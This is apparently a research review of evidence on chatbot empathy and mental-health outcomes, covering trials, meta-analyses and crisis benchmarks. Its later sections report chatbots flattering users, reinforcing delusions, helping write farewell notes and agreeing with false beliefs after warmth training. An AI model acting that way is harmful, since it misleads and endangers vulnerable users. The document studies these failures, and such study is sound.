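The feedback came from an older language system that drew on 28,718 records from previous users, and it may have been much less convincing than a current model's replies. The trial is therefore good evidence that simple sympathetic messages add little to a self-help course for people with mild symptoms. A modern chatbot might do better, but showing that would require another trial.

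### A chatbot against group therapy

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of a chatbot with human-led care. The researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to Kai, a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waitlist. After 12 weeks, students who used Kai scored 2.2 points lower on the GAD-7 than students in either of the other groups. They also scored 2.0 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the waitlist group and reported better wellbeing. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ.

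A second paper by the same team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026), appears to describe the same trial with 977 of the students. It gives the average scores at each stage:

| Scale and group | Start | 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7: Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| GAD-7: group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
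| GAD-7: waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
| PHQ-9: Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| PHQ-9: group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| PHQ-9: waitlist | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

Anxiety fell by only 0.9 points among students who used Kai. More than half of their advantage came from the other students becoming more anxious. The trial ran from April to October 2025, a period that included Israel's war with Iran in June, so it may have been an unusually bad time to be waiting for help. A chatbot that answers during an air-raid alert could also be more useful then than a weekly meeting. The difference might have been smaller in a calmer year.

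The group therapy was also a weak comparison. A psychologist led weekly 90-minute sessions for about 20 students at a time, and on average these students became as anxious as those who had no treatment. The result shows that Kai did better than this particular course of group therapy, but not how it would compare with individual therapy or with a group small enough for everyone to speak at length.

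The groups differed much more among students who started with high anxiety. Of those who initially scored 10 or more on the GAD-7, 57% of the Kai group had dropped below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 10% in group therapy and 7% on the waitlist. The last two figures are surprisingly low, because high scores usually fall somewhat on their own. In the Swedish trial, about a third of the waitlist group improved by at least 30% in four weeks. The war may partly explain the low figures, but another trial would need to confirm a gap this wide.

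Time in treatment was probably similar. Kai's users spent an estimated 82 minutes a week with it, while the therapy groups attended about 10 of their 12 sessions, or roughly 77 minutes a week. But Kai was available whenever students felt anxious, and it tailored its advice to each of them. It also combined conversation with morning messages, evening reflections, breathing exercises, a journal, reminders and weekly progress summaries. Because Kai and group therapy differed in nearly every component, we can learn even less about empathy from this trial than from a comparison between two chatbots.

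In the final week, 61% of Kai's users were still active. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* (2026) reports that about 35% of each group was missing from the three-month follow-up. Students rated their own symptoms and knew which treatment they had received. But the data analysts did not know which group was which, and the assistant who randomly assigned the students had no connection with the company that makes Kai.

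### Alliance, engagement and symptoms

Shoshani and colleagues also found that students who reported a stronger alliance with Kai used it more (standardised coefficient 0.31) and had a greater reduction in symptoms (−0.58). ReachMD summarises the link between alliance and symptoms as indirect. On this account, students who feel a bond with the chatbot talk to it more, which reduces their symptoms.

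In such a model, the strength of an indirect path is the product of its two links. In the second paper, the link between messages sent and anxiety is −0.44. If the two estimates can be combined, the path through use is 0.31 × −0.44, or about −0.14. This is about a quarter of the −0.58 between alliance and symptoms, so most of the association would have to come from something other than how much students used Kai. The calculation is rough because the two models covered different outcomes and slightly different sets of students.

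The rest could be a direct benefit of feeling understood. The effect could equally run the other way, since students whose anxiety is easing have good reason to think well of the chatbot. A hopeful student might also rate the alliance highly, write more messages and report fewer symptoms, without any of these causing the others. The researchers could randomly assign students to use Kai, but not to feel close to it or to write to it a certain amount. Lonely students wrote about twice as much to Kai as less lonely ones, so heavy users already differed from light users before sending any messages.

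Across the trials, high alliance scores do not go neatly with clear benefits:

| Chatbot | Alliance score | Position on the scale, from lowest (0%) to highest (100%) | Symptoms compared with a waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 3.59 (1 to 5) | 65% | Clearly lower |
| Woebot, both versions | 3.9 (1 to 5, bond only) | 73% | Not measured |
| Swedish CBT chatbot | 24.2 (0 to 30) | 81% | No reliable difference after treatment |
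| Swedish psychodynamic chatbot | 25.1 (0 to 30) | 84% | No reliable difference after treatment |

The questionnaires differ, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The Swedish scores also come from the fourth week, by which time some dissatisfied users had probably left. But if a strong alliance were enough to relieve symptoms, the Swedish chatbots should have beaten the waitlist easily. In that trial, people with a stronger alliance tended to finish with less social anxiety, though the result could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). The analysis included only 38 people, so it could have reliably detected only a very large effect.

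Good alliance scores are also common among chatbots. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, reports averages of 3.36 out of 5 for alliance overall and 3.80 for the bond, and describes them as close to the scores for CBT with a human therapist. A score in this range is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot works. Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment supports this, since its warmer chatbots made people feel more understood but no healthier.

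An alliance score can also fail to reflect unpleasant effects. In the Swedish trial, 69% of the 45 people who answered questions about side effects attributed at least one to the treatment, most often the return of unpleasant memories. Some discomfort is normal in therapy, especially when people face what they fear. But one participant asked for limits on daily use because the app kept responding no matter what, which became overwhelming.

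People can misjudge human help in the same way. In the Israeli trial, 91% of the students in group therapy said the sessions were helpful, although anxiety had risen as much in their group as among the students still waiting.

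## Pooled trials and the link between empathy and symptom change

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it can detect effects that a single chatbot trial would miss. Researchers can also use one to compare trials of programmes that offer empathic replies with trials of programmes that don't. Psychotherapy researchers have long pooled studies of human therapists, and their results give a benchmark for chatbots.

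### Empathy in human therapists

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Therapists' empathy had a correlation of 0.28 with how well their clients did (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33), almost the same as the correlation for the therapeutic alliance. Elliott and colleagues also convert the correlation to a d of 0.58, but this is not an estimate of a treatment effect, because nobody had randomly assigned clients to therapists with high or low empathy.

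Clients who are getting better may be easier to empathise with. People who arrive less ill, or readier to talk, may also receive more empathy and recover faster. Ratings of empathy by clients, observers or therapists predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately the therapist understood the client. Feeling understood may help people more than being understood accurately. Alternatively, clients who feel better may rate everything highly, but that wouldn't explain why observers' ratings also predicted outcome better than accuracy tests.

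The same correlation may not apply to what chatbots do most. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) looked at how often therapists show understanding by reflecting back what a client has said. Across 43 samples with 2,710 clients, reflecting more often had almost no relation to how well therapy went. For outcomes after treatment, the correlation was 0.03. Paraphrasing and validation make up much of the template that AI replies follow, so a chatbot that does more of both may not help people as much as a correlation of 0.28 suggests.

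This null result has weaknesses. When a study reported only that a result was not significant, the researchers entered a correlation of zero, which pulls the average towards zero. Therapists may also reflect more with clients who are stuck, which could hide a benefit. Elliott and colleagues think the effect depends on timing and on whether the therapist notices a wrong guess. In one session they describe, a therapist guessed at why a client called Paula felt like a failure. Paula sighed, stayed silent for almost nine seconds and then said "no". A therapist could have backed off when she sighed, but a text chatbot would have had to wait for her to type that the guess was wrong.

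### Programmes with and without empathic replies

The most direct pooled evidence on empathic software comes from *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which covers 32 randomised trials with 6,089 participants. Only 16 of the trials tested ordinary chatbots. Six tested animated characters, five tested virtual reality programmes, mostly for phobias, and five used avatars, including ones that imitate the hostile voice a patient hears so that the patient can practise standing up to it. The total number of participants also overstates the evidence, because one trial recruited 2,668 of them and lost 83%.

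Depression improved more with these programmes than in the control groups, with a g of 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38). This is about 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 if scores have a standard deviation of 6. The effect on generalised anxiety was also 0.29. The effect on depression was smaller at follow-up, at 0.16, and was 0.01 in comparisons with 17 weeks or more of follow-up.

The researchers then separated programmes that offered "emotional and empathic responses" from those that did not:

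| Outcome | Effect with empathic responses (comparisons) | Effect without (comparisons) | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.46 (16) | 0.14 (11) | .008 |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.34 (10) | 0.12 (8) | .02 |
| Specific anxieties, such as phobias | 1.96 (2) | 0.28 (16) | <.001 |
| Quality of life | 0.43 (8) | 0.14 (4) | .047 |
| General distress | 0.61 (6) | 0.25 (6) | .03 |
| Stress | 0.46 (4) | 0.04 (3) | .04 |

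The gap for depression corresponds to about two points on the PHQ-9. Of the 11 features that He and colleagues tested, only empathic responses made a significant difference to all six outcomes. These six results are not independent, though, because many trials measured several outcomes in the same people.

The very large figure of 1.96 for specific anxieties probably came from virtual reality programmes, not chatbots. All the comparisons for this outcome tested one or the other. The two chatbot comparisons averaged 0.03, and the two empathic comparisons averaged 1.96. The results within each pair were similar, so the empathic comparisons must have been of virtual reality programmes. These programmes let people practise facing a fear, such as a fear of heights, which is an effective treatment even without a sympathetic guide.

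### Other explanations for the gap

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the programme, so the groups should be alike in other respects. Nothing similar decided which trials tested empathic programmes. Their designers may also have put more work into personalisation, concentrated on depression, or chosen easier control groups. In this meta-analysis, each of these went with larger effects on depression:

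- Personalised programmes had an effect of 0.44, compared with 0.17 for the others.
- Programmes aimed directly at depression had an effect of 0.61, compared with 0.18.
- The effect was 0.48 against a waitlist and 0.47 against information such as an e-book, but 0.20 against active controls (p = .05 for the overall difference).

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that empathic replies did nothing, but that all 16 empathic comparisons tested personalised programmes. The empathic group would then average 0.44. The other 11 comparisons would consist of one personalised programme and ten that were not, and would average 0.19. The same calculation for the other two features gives similar results:

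| What empathic programmes might have had in common | Expected effect with empathic responses | Expected effect without |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| A direct focus on depression | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Easier control groups | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| *Actual result* | *0.46* | *0.14* |

These figures use simple averages and assume the maximum possible overlap, which is unlikely for any one feature. But several partial overlaps could produce the same gap. He and colleagues tested each feature separately, so their analysis can't show how much of the difference would remain after accounting for the other features.

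The same method also gave a smaller effect on depression for programmes that sent automatic reminders (0.19) than for those that did not (0.43). He and colleagues suggest that reminders annoy people, though they note that earlier meta-analyses of smartphone programmes found the opposite. It is at least as likely that the trials with reminders differed in some other way. The result on empathy is open to similar doubt because it comes from the same method.

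The trials also predate ChatGPT, which was released six months after the search ended in May 2022, so "empathic responses" would often have meant sympathetic lines written in advance. The yes-or-no label doesn't record how good those lines were or whether users felt understood. The label would be even less useful now, because almost any chatbot built on a large language model writes sympathetic replies unless its developers tell it not to.

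### Newer meta-analyses

Three meta-analyses from 2025 and 2026 include more recent trials. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials of chatbots that compose at least some of their own replies. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focused on depression and rated how emotionally responsive each chatbot was. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covered chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy.

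| Meta-analysis | Trials | Effect on depression (95% interval) | Measure of empathy | Larger effect on symptoms with more empathy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32 | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) | Empathic responses, yes or no | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | None, but compared social and task-oriented chatbots | Larger for social chatbots |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | Emotional responsiveness, rated 1 to 5 | No clear difference |
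| Hang and colleagues | 15 | 0.36 (0.20 to 0.51) | None | Not tested |

The average effect on depression is small to medium in all four, but it varies a great deal between trials. Huang and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could range from a very large benefit (1.50) to moderate harm (−0.58). After they adjusted for small trials with poor results that may have gone unpublished, their average fell from 0.46 to 0.13. The evidence on anxiety is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable effect, and neither did Hang and colleagues after adjusting for publication bias. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, the review of reviews, reports short-term effects on depression of about 0.2 to 0.6, smaller or inconsistent effects on anxiety, and little evidence beyond 12 weeks.

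These meta-analyses are not independent either. All three newer ones include the trials of two Chinese chatbots, XiaoE and Emohaa, and five of Huang's 11 trials are also among Hang's 15.

Huang and colleagues provide the only recent test of empathy. Two reviewers read each trial's published description and rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness, meaning its ability to adapt its empathic replies to the user. Trials of highly responsive chatbots had an average effect on depression of 0.63 (0.19 to 1.07), and the others averaged 0.42 (0.09 to 0.76). Huang and colleagues report no test of this difference of 0.21, but judging from the intervals, its margin of error is about 0.55, so it could easily be due to chance. Eleven trials are too few to rule out either a large benefit of empathy or none, so the result is also compatible with the gap that He and colleagues found.

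The article gives the effect for highly responsive chatbots as 0.55 in its text but 0.63 in its table. It also reports a p-value of .01 for the overall effect, which cannot be right for a confidence interval that includes zero. In discussing how often people used the chatbots, the researchers treat one trial's large fall in depression as a poor result, apparently because they misread the minus sign.

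Responsiveness had a clearer link with whether people finished the programme. In trials of highly responsive chatbots, the odds of finishing were about three times as high in the chatbot group as in the control group (odds ratio 3.03). In the other trials, the odds were slightly lower in the chatbot group than in the control group (0.87). This difference is probably not due to chance, and it fits the Japanese trial in which sympathetic feedback kept more people in an online course without easing their depression.

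But empathy again came with other features. Trials with well-tailored feedback (4.62 against 0.90) and those with frequent conversations (4.18 against 0.75) had similar advantages in completion. XiaoE scored 4.75 out of 5 for emotional responsiveness and was in the high group for all six features the reviewers rated. If people stayed with XiaoE, this kind of comparison can't show which of the six features was the reason.

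Zhang and colleagues did not code empathy. Their closest distinction was between "social-oriented" chatbots, which mainly offer conversation, emotional support or companionship, and "task-oriented" ones, which provide information or help with exercises and skills. After adjustment for the type of control group and for human help, the social chatbots had an effect of 0.77 on mental health problems and the task-oriented ones had an effect of 0.007. This difference may not mean that warmth helps more than technique, because the pooled trials included chatbots that helped students practise spoken English and others that explained knee surgery or anaesthesia to patients. If these counted as task-oriented, as the definition suggests, they would lower that group's average even if therapy exercises help.

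Zhang and colleagues also required a comparison group without a chatbot, and they excluded one trial because all its control groups used chatbots. This rule makes sense for estimating whether chatbots work at all, but it excludes the most informative trials of empathy. To isolate the effect of empathy, a trial must give both groups a chatbot and make one chatbot less empathic.

Hang and colleagues tested the effects of particular therapy techniques, the type of control group and whether a chatbot used text, voice or images, but not empathy. Their results are another reason to be careful when comparing trials. The effect on depression was larger against active controls (0.49) than against waitlists (0.20), the reverse of what He and colleagues found, although the difference could be due to chance. Chatbots that combined text with voice or images had an effect of 0.82, compared with 0.24 for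 the rest, but there were only two such chatbots, one of which was XiaoE.

### What a mediation analysis needs

All of these comparisons treat empathy as a moderator, a feature with which the size of the effect varies. The claim that people recover because they feel understood is about a mediator, a step through which the treatment works. Empathy could be a moderator across trials without helping users, for example if empathic programmes did better only because their designers also wrote better exercises.

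As in the analysis of the Israeli chatbot Kai, the indirect effect is the product of two links:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much the empathic version raises users' sense of being understood, and b is how much a given rise in that feeling lowers their symptoms. Suppose the correlation of 0.28 among human therapists were entirely causal and also applied to chatbots. If an empathic version raised the feeling of being understood by half a standard deviation, symptoms would fall by 0.5 × 0.28, or 0.14 standard deviations, which is a little under one point on the PHQ-9.

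The same assumption lets us check the result from He and colleagues. If feeling understood accounted for their whole gap of 0.32 in depression, empathic programmes would have to raise that feeling by 0.32 ÷ 0.28, or more than a full standard deviation. This is possible if the other programmes were very cold, but it seems a large effect for scripted sympathy. Even on generous assumptions, some of the gap probably has another cause.

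Estimating a is fairly easy because researchers can randomly assign people to a more or less empathic chatbot and ask both groups how understood they feel. A waitlist can't serve as the comparison group here, since people on it have no chatbot to rate.

Estimating b is much harder because users who already feel better may rate a chatbot more generously. Researchers therefore need to measure both symptoms and how understood users feel early on. They can then check whether users who felt more understood later improved more than others whose symptoms had changed by the same amount up to that point.

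Correct timing doesn't rule out confounders, which are things that affect both the feeling and the symptoms, as hopefulness may have done among Kai's users. Researchers can measure hopefulness, initial symptoms and support from friends, and adjust for them, but they can't be sure they have included every confounder. Time spent with the chatbot is another complication. The analysis by He and colleagues found larger effects on depression and anxiety in trials where people talked to the programme for longer each day. Empathy might cause people to talk for longer, and so help them indirectly, or people who were already improving might have had more energy to talk.

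None of the four chatbot meta-analyses pooled results that meet these requirements. They combined symptom scores from the start and end of treatment, and the two that coded empathy did so from descriptions of the programmes instead of asking users. The review of reviews reports average alliance scores, which can't show whether people with stronger bonds improved more. The Israeli trial of Kai found a strong link between alliance and symptoms among individual users, but the researchers did not randomly vary how empathic Kai was.

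For human therapists, Elliott and colleagues recommend looking at shorter periods. Some of the studies they pooled recorded what a client said immediately after each reflection, which makes the order of events clear. On average, reflections made no difference there either (a correlation of −0.01). Chatbot researchers could run experiments, because a program can randomly decide whether to include a reflection in each message and record what the user writes next. This would show whether reflections help people open up or try a suggestion, but finding out whether doing so made them less depressed would still take weeks of follow-up.

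## Tests and records of chatbots in everyday use

Most people who confide in a chatbot never take part in a trial, so nobody measures their symptoms before or after they use it. Researchers learn about these users from surveys, online posts and company records. They can also test the chatbots by sending them messages like those that distressed people write.

### Who asks a chatbot for support

The psychologist Dorit Hadar Shoval and her colleagues surveyed 584 Israeli adults who had used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar chatbot in the previous year. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026), 29.3% had ever asked for emotional support, advice on coping or help with their mental health, including 47% of those in severe distress. Women and younger people were more likely to have asked. The survey didn't distinguish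 a single conversation from daily use, or assess whether the conversations helped or harmed anyone.

*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, which appears to be a preprint of the same survey, also looked at how people relate to those close to them. People who tend to worry about being abandoned used chatbots for support more often, but mainly because they were more distressed. People who dislike relying on others used them less, even at the same level of distress. Perhaps confiding in a chatbot feels too much like confiding in a person, even though they owe it nothing in return, or perhaps they would rather not discuss their feelings at all.

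*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions to find out what attracts people to chatbots for emotional support. Users valued a listener that was always available, kept them anonymous, didn't judge them and couldn't be burdened by their troubles. They used chatbots for company, for advice on coping, to rehearse difficult conversations and to think through religious questions. Many reported benefits, while others described becoming dependent or getting unreliable advice. Much of the appeal depends little on how empathic the replies are, because a fairly cold chatbot would also be anonymous and always available.

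A review of 21 studies, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026, found that users praised chatbots' empathy but that engagement often fell. When many users leave, praise from those who remain can be misleading. For example, if 60 of a chatbot's 100 users stop within a month and 36 of the remaining 40 call it caring, a survey of current users would show 90% approval. The survey would leave out the 60 who stopped, who may have found the chatbot useless or may have recovered and no longer needed it.

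Even a survey that reached everyone couldn't show that the chatbot had helped, because it would have no comparison group. In the Israeli figures, for example, distressed people used chatbots more, which could be because distress leads people to use chatbots or because chatbots make people more distressed. People who post on Reddit may also differ from other users, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

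### Loneliness and dependence among ChatGPT users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional ChatGPT use in 2025. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. The great majority of conversations contained no emotional cues, and a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the cues found. Very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence.

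The rarity of emotional conversations is consistent with the Israeli survey, which counted people rather than conversations. Someone who asks ChatGPT about recipes and spreadsheets 300 times a year, and about a bereavement once, would count in the survey as having sought support, but only one of their 301 conversations in the records would be emotional.

The second study was a four-week trial with 981 people that used the engaging and formal ChatGPT voices described earlier. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of the two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily, especially with the formal voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional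 dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence.

In every condition, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers randomised the voice and the topic, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any participants would have been less lonely without one.

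The formal voice and the non-personal topics didn't protect people from dependence, which suggests that empathy isn't its main cause. But an engaging voice isn't the same as an empathic reply, and in the relationship-seeking trial, which controlled warmth more precisely, the warmer chatbots left people more attached. So warmth probably contributes to attachment, but people can still become dependent on a chatbot with a cool manner.

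### Replies to people in low moods

Chin, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, examined how SimSimi, a social chatbot, replied to messages about low mood. They started with 6,850 exchanges from 2016 to 2021. About 75% of the relevant messages simply expressed a depressed feeling, such as "I'm sad", and 4% asked for ways to cope. They classed 29% of SimSimi's replies as empathetic, 27% as active listening and 22% as open-ended questions.

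SimSimi answers by searching a database of more than 100 million exchanges, many of which earlier users taught it. A sympathetic reply could therefore be a sentence that a stranger typed years ago for somebody else, though it may still have been what the user needed.

The researchers then sent similar messages to eight commercial products. Replika, a companion chatbot, responded with empathy in 28 of 36 replies. Woebot nearly always asked a clarifying question. Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant mostly returned search results, which the researchers classed as informational, along with 40 of ChatGPT's 42 replies. Some products gave irrelevant answers or ignored the emotional part of the message.

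ChatGPT's result looks surprising given the rating studies, in which its replies were rated more empathic than doctors'. The way replies were coded may explain part of the difference. For SimSimi, the three supportive categories add up to the published total, so each reply apparently received only one label. If the same applied to ChatGPT, a reply that opened with sympathy and continued with a page of information could be counted only as information. The version of ChatGPT and the wording of the message would also matter. The percentages are rough because each product had only 17 to 42 replies.

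The failures in this study involved too little empathy. It is uncertain whether more empathy would have helped, because nobody asked the SimSimi users how they felt afterwards, and the researchers themselves wrote the messages to the eight products. A person who only says "I'm sad" may want company or may want to be asked what happened, so Replika's sympathy and Woebot's question would each suit some people.

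### Replies in a crisis

In an October 2026 TIME article, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix reported on research that found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. Rein, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, describe the same pattern in detail in *DistressBench* (2026).

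Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also settled on a checklist of what a good reply should do, with each item weighted from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of the checklists, but the clinicians rewrote nearly nine-tenths of the drafted items and added many of their own. Three AI judges decided which items each reply met. The reply's score is the weight of those items divided by the total weight. Suppose a checklist gives 15 points for recognising suicidal intent, 10 for naming a crisis line and 5 for compassion. A compassionate reply that recognises the suicidal intent but names no crisis line would score 20 out of 30, or 67%.

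The median score across 25 models was 71.4%, and the best model reached 88.4%. The clinicians' own model answers scored 98.7%, although they wrote those with the checklist in front of them. The models did much better at some things than at others:

| What the checklist items covered | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
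| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to specific help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

When a model met every item about recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one item about specific help 35.3% of the time. Most of these failures were partial. The researchers read 200 of the conversations with a missed item and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, though the guidance was often generic or incomplete. The other 5.5% offered no route at any point. That is about 2% of all the conversations in which the model had fully recognised the crisis, which is still a serious failure rate for people who may be suicidal.

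Several models met more than 85% of the compassion items but fewer than half of the de-escalation items, a pattern Rein and colleagues call "warmth without intervention". The evidence suggests that being warm did not keep the models from intervening. They were free to write more, and longer replies generally scored higher. One model also had the best score in five of the seven areas, so doing well in one area didn't require doing badly in the others.

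A follow-up test suggests another reason. The researchers showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one of the model's own that had missed an item and another that met it. For 85% of the lost weight, a model could identify the reply that met the item when given the item's wording, but didn't choose that reply as the better message without the wording. Of the models' written explanations, 39% defended leaving out specific help and only 5% defended leaving out compassion. The models seem to apply a different standard from the test's for what a good reply contains, although these explanations are generated text and may not reflect how the models produced the original replies.

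The researchers never varied the models' warmth, so they can't rule out that it plays some part. Warmth clearly wasn't the cause in one case, where a service returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. It did so in 34% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in under 1% of those about planning suicide. Its safety filter seems to have reacted more to angry language than to danger.

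These conversations were short, usually with three messages from the user. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes longer tests by Mpathic, a Seattle company, with 300 clinician-designed role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The six chatbots tested mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide, but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. A chatbot can respond sympathetically to each message and still miss a risk that only shows across several messages.

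Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, also tested chatbots by simulating more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Replies increasingly combined supportive and harmful content, such as a suggestion to seek help followed by the note itself. The expressions of concern did not cause the harm, since older models had often produced the harmful content without them.

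### Over-validation

Empathy is more likely to cause over-validation than any other failure, because over-validation is a kind of empathic response in the wrong place. Suppose the woman in the car park writes that her colleagues all want her gone. If the chatbot replies "That must be a horrible thing to feel", it accepts her feeling. If it replies "You can tell when you aren't wanted", it also accepts her belief, though it has only her word for it. A good listener might ask what had happened that week to make her think so.

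Some beliefs do more harm the more often somebody affirms them. If someone asks a chatbot each morning whether it would be all right to stay at home, a chatbot that puts their comfort first will agree each time. They feel relieved, but going out becomes harder. People with severe anxiety can fall into the same pattern when they ask for reassurance. The relief is brief, so they ask again, and they never find out that they could have managed without it. *Is AI making your crisis worse?* (Goichman-Magril, 2026) reports a clinical psychologist's warning that chatbots validate too readily and that repeated reassurance may reinforce unhealthy patterns.

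The most serious cases involve delusions. Huang and colleagues found Reddit users disagreeing about whether particular conversations were validating or fed a delusion. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one of Google's smaller models misbehave. The testers identified at least one violation in 18 of them. In fifteen, the model flattered or agreed with the user inappropriately, and in ten it reinforced psychosis. Because the testers were trying to produce failures, these numbers don't measure how often ordinary users would see them. The conversations show that a model can behave well for a few turns and badly later on.

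A reply can also offer comfort in place of practical help without affirming anything false. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, give the example of someone who has lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that says to take time and lean on friends is kind and accurate, but it doesn't answer the question. They call this "goal displacement" and detect it with a deletion test, in which a rater mentally removes every purely supportive sentence and judges whether the rest still properly answers the question.

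Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models. When a scenario included a practical obstacle that the reply needed to address, the rate of displacement ranged from 0% to 37.7%, depending on the model. Rates are probably lower in ordinary use, because Ariel and Laban chose scenarios that invited displacement. Models that people prefer in side-by-side votes tended to have lower rates (a correlation of −0.71 across 15 models), and newer models had much lower rates than older ones from the same company.

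They also tested the reverse, with 35 scenarios in which a distressed person had no practical problem to solve and mainly needed comfort. Up to 41.9% of a model's replies offered unrequested solutions instead. Some models that often did this almost never made the opposite mistake. Offering unrequested solutions fits the common template of AI replies, which moves on to advice without asking whether the person wants any.

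The deletion test can't show that warmth caused a reply to lack substance, because the model might have written a thin answer in a flat tone too. Ariel and Laban found that displacement is different from flattery. In one set of scenarios, 35% of replies flattered the user or protected their self-image, but only 7.5% failed to give a substantive answer. They also followed one open model, OLMo-2, through its training. In scenarios that combined distress with an obstacle, displacement was 52.3% after the model had learned from example conversations and 13.8% after it had also learned from comparisons between better and worse replies. So training on preferences can reduce empty comfort, though it can also teach a model to over-validate. The result presumably depends on which replies the comparisons favour.

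### Training a model to be warmer

Testing whether warmth itself causes errors requires changing only the warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, with more empathy and validation but the same content. Then they trained each model on the rewritten replies.

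The original and warm versions answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions made more errors on all four kinds, with increases of between 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) and 8.6 (medicine). The researchers also added a sentence or two to the questions, to see what difference the user's situation made:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm version (percentage points) |
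|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. The article's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions, so it must be describing the models or conditions that were worse affected.

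The researchers checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics (apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test), and they refused harmful requests about as often, so the training hadn't damaged them in general. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the most important control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also increased errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

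Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They argue that the comparison also needs models trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. The cold control doesn't provide this, because the cold replies had a new style too. They trained three small models on about ten times as many conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. On three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had also used, accuracy changed as follows:

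| Test | Llama: original replies / warm | Qwen: original / warm | DeepSeek: original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| General knowledge | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medicine | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

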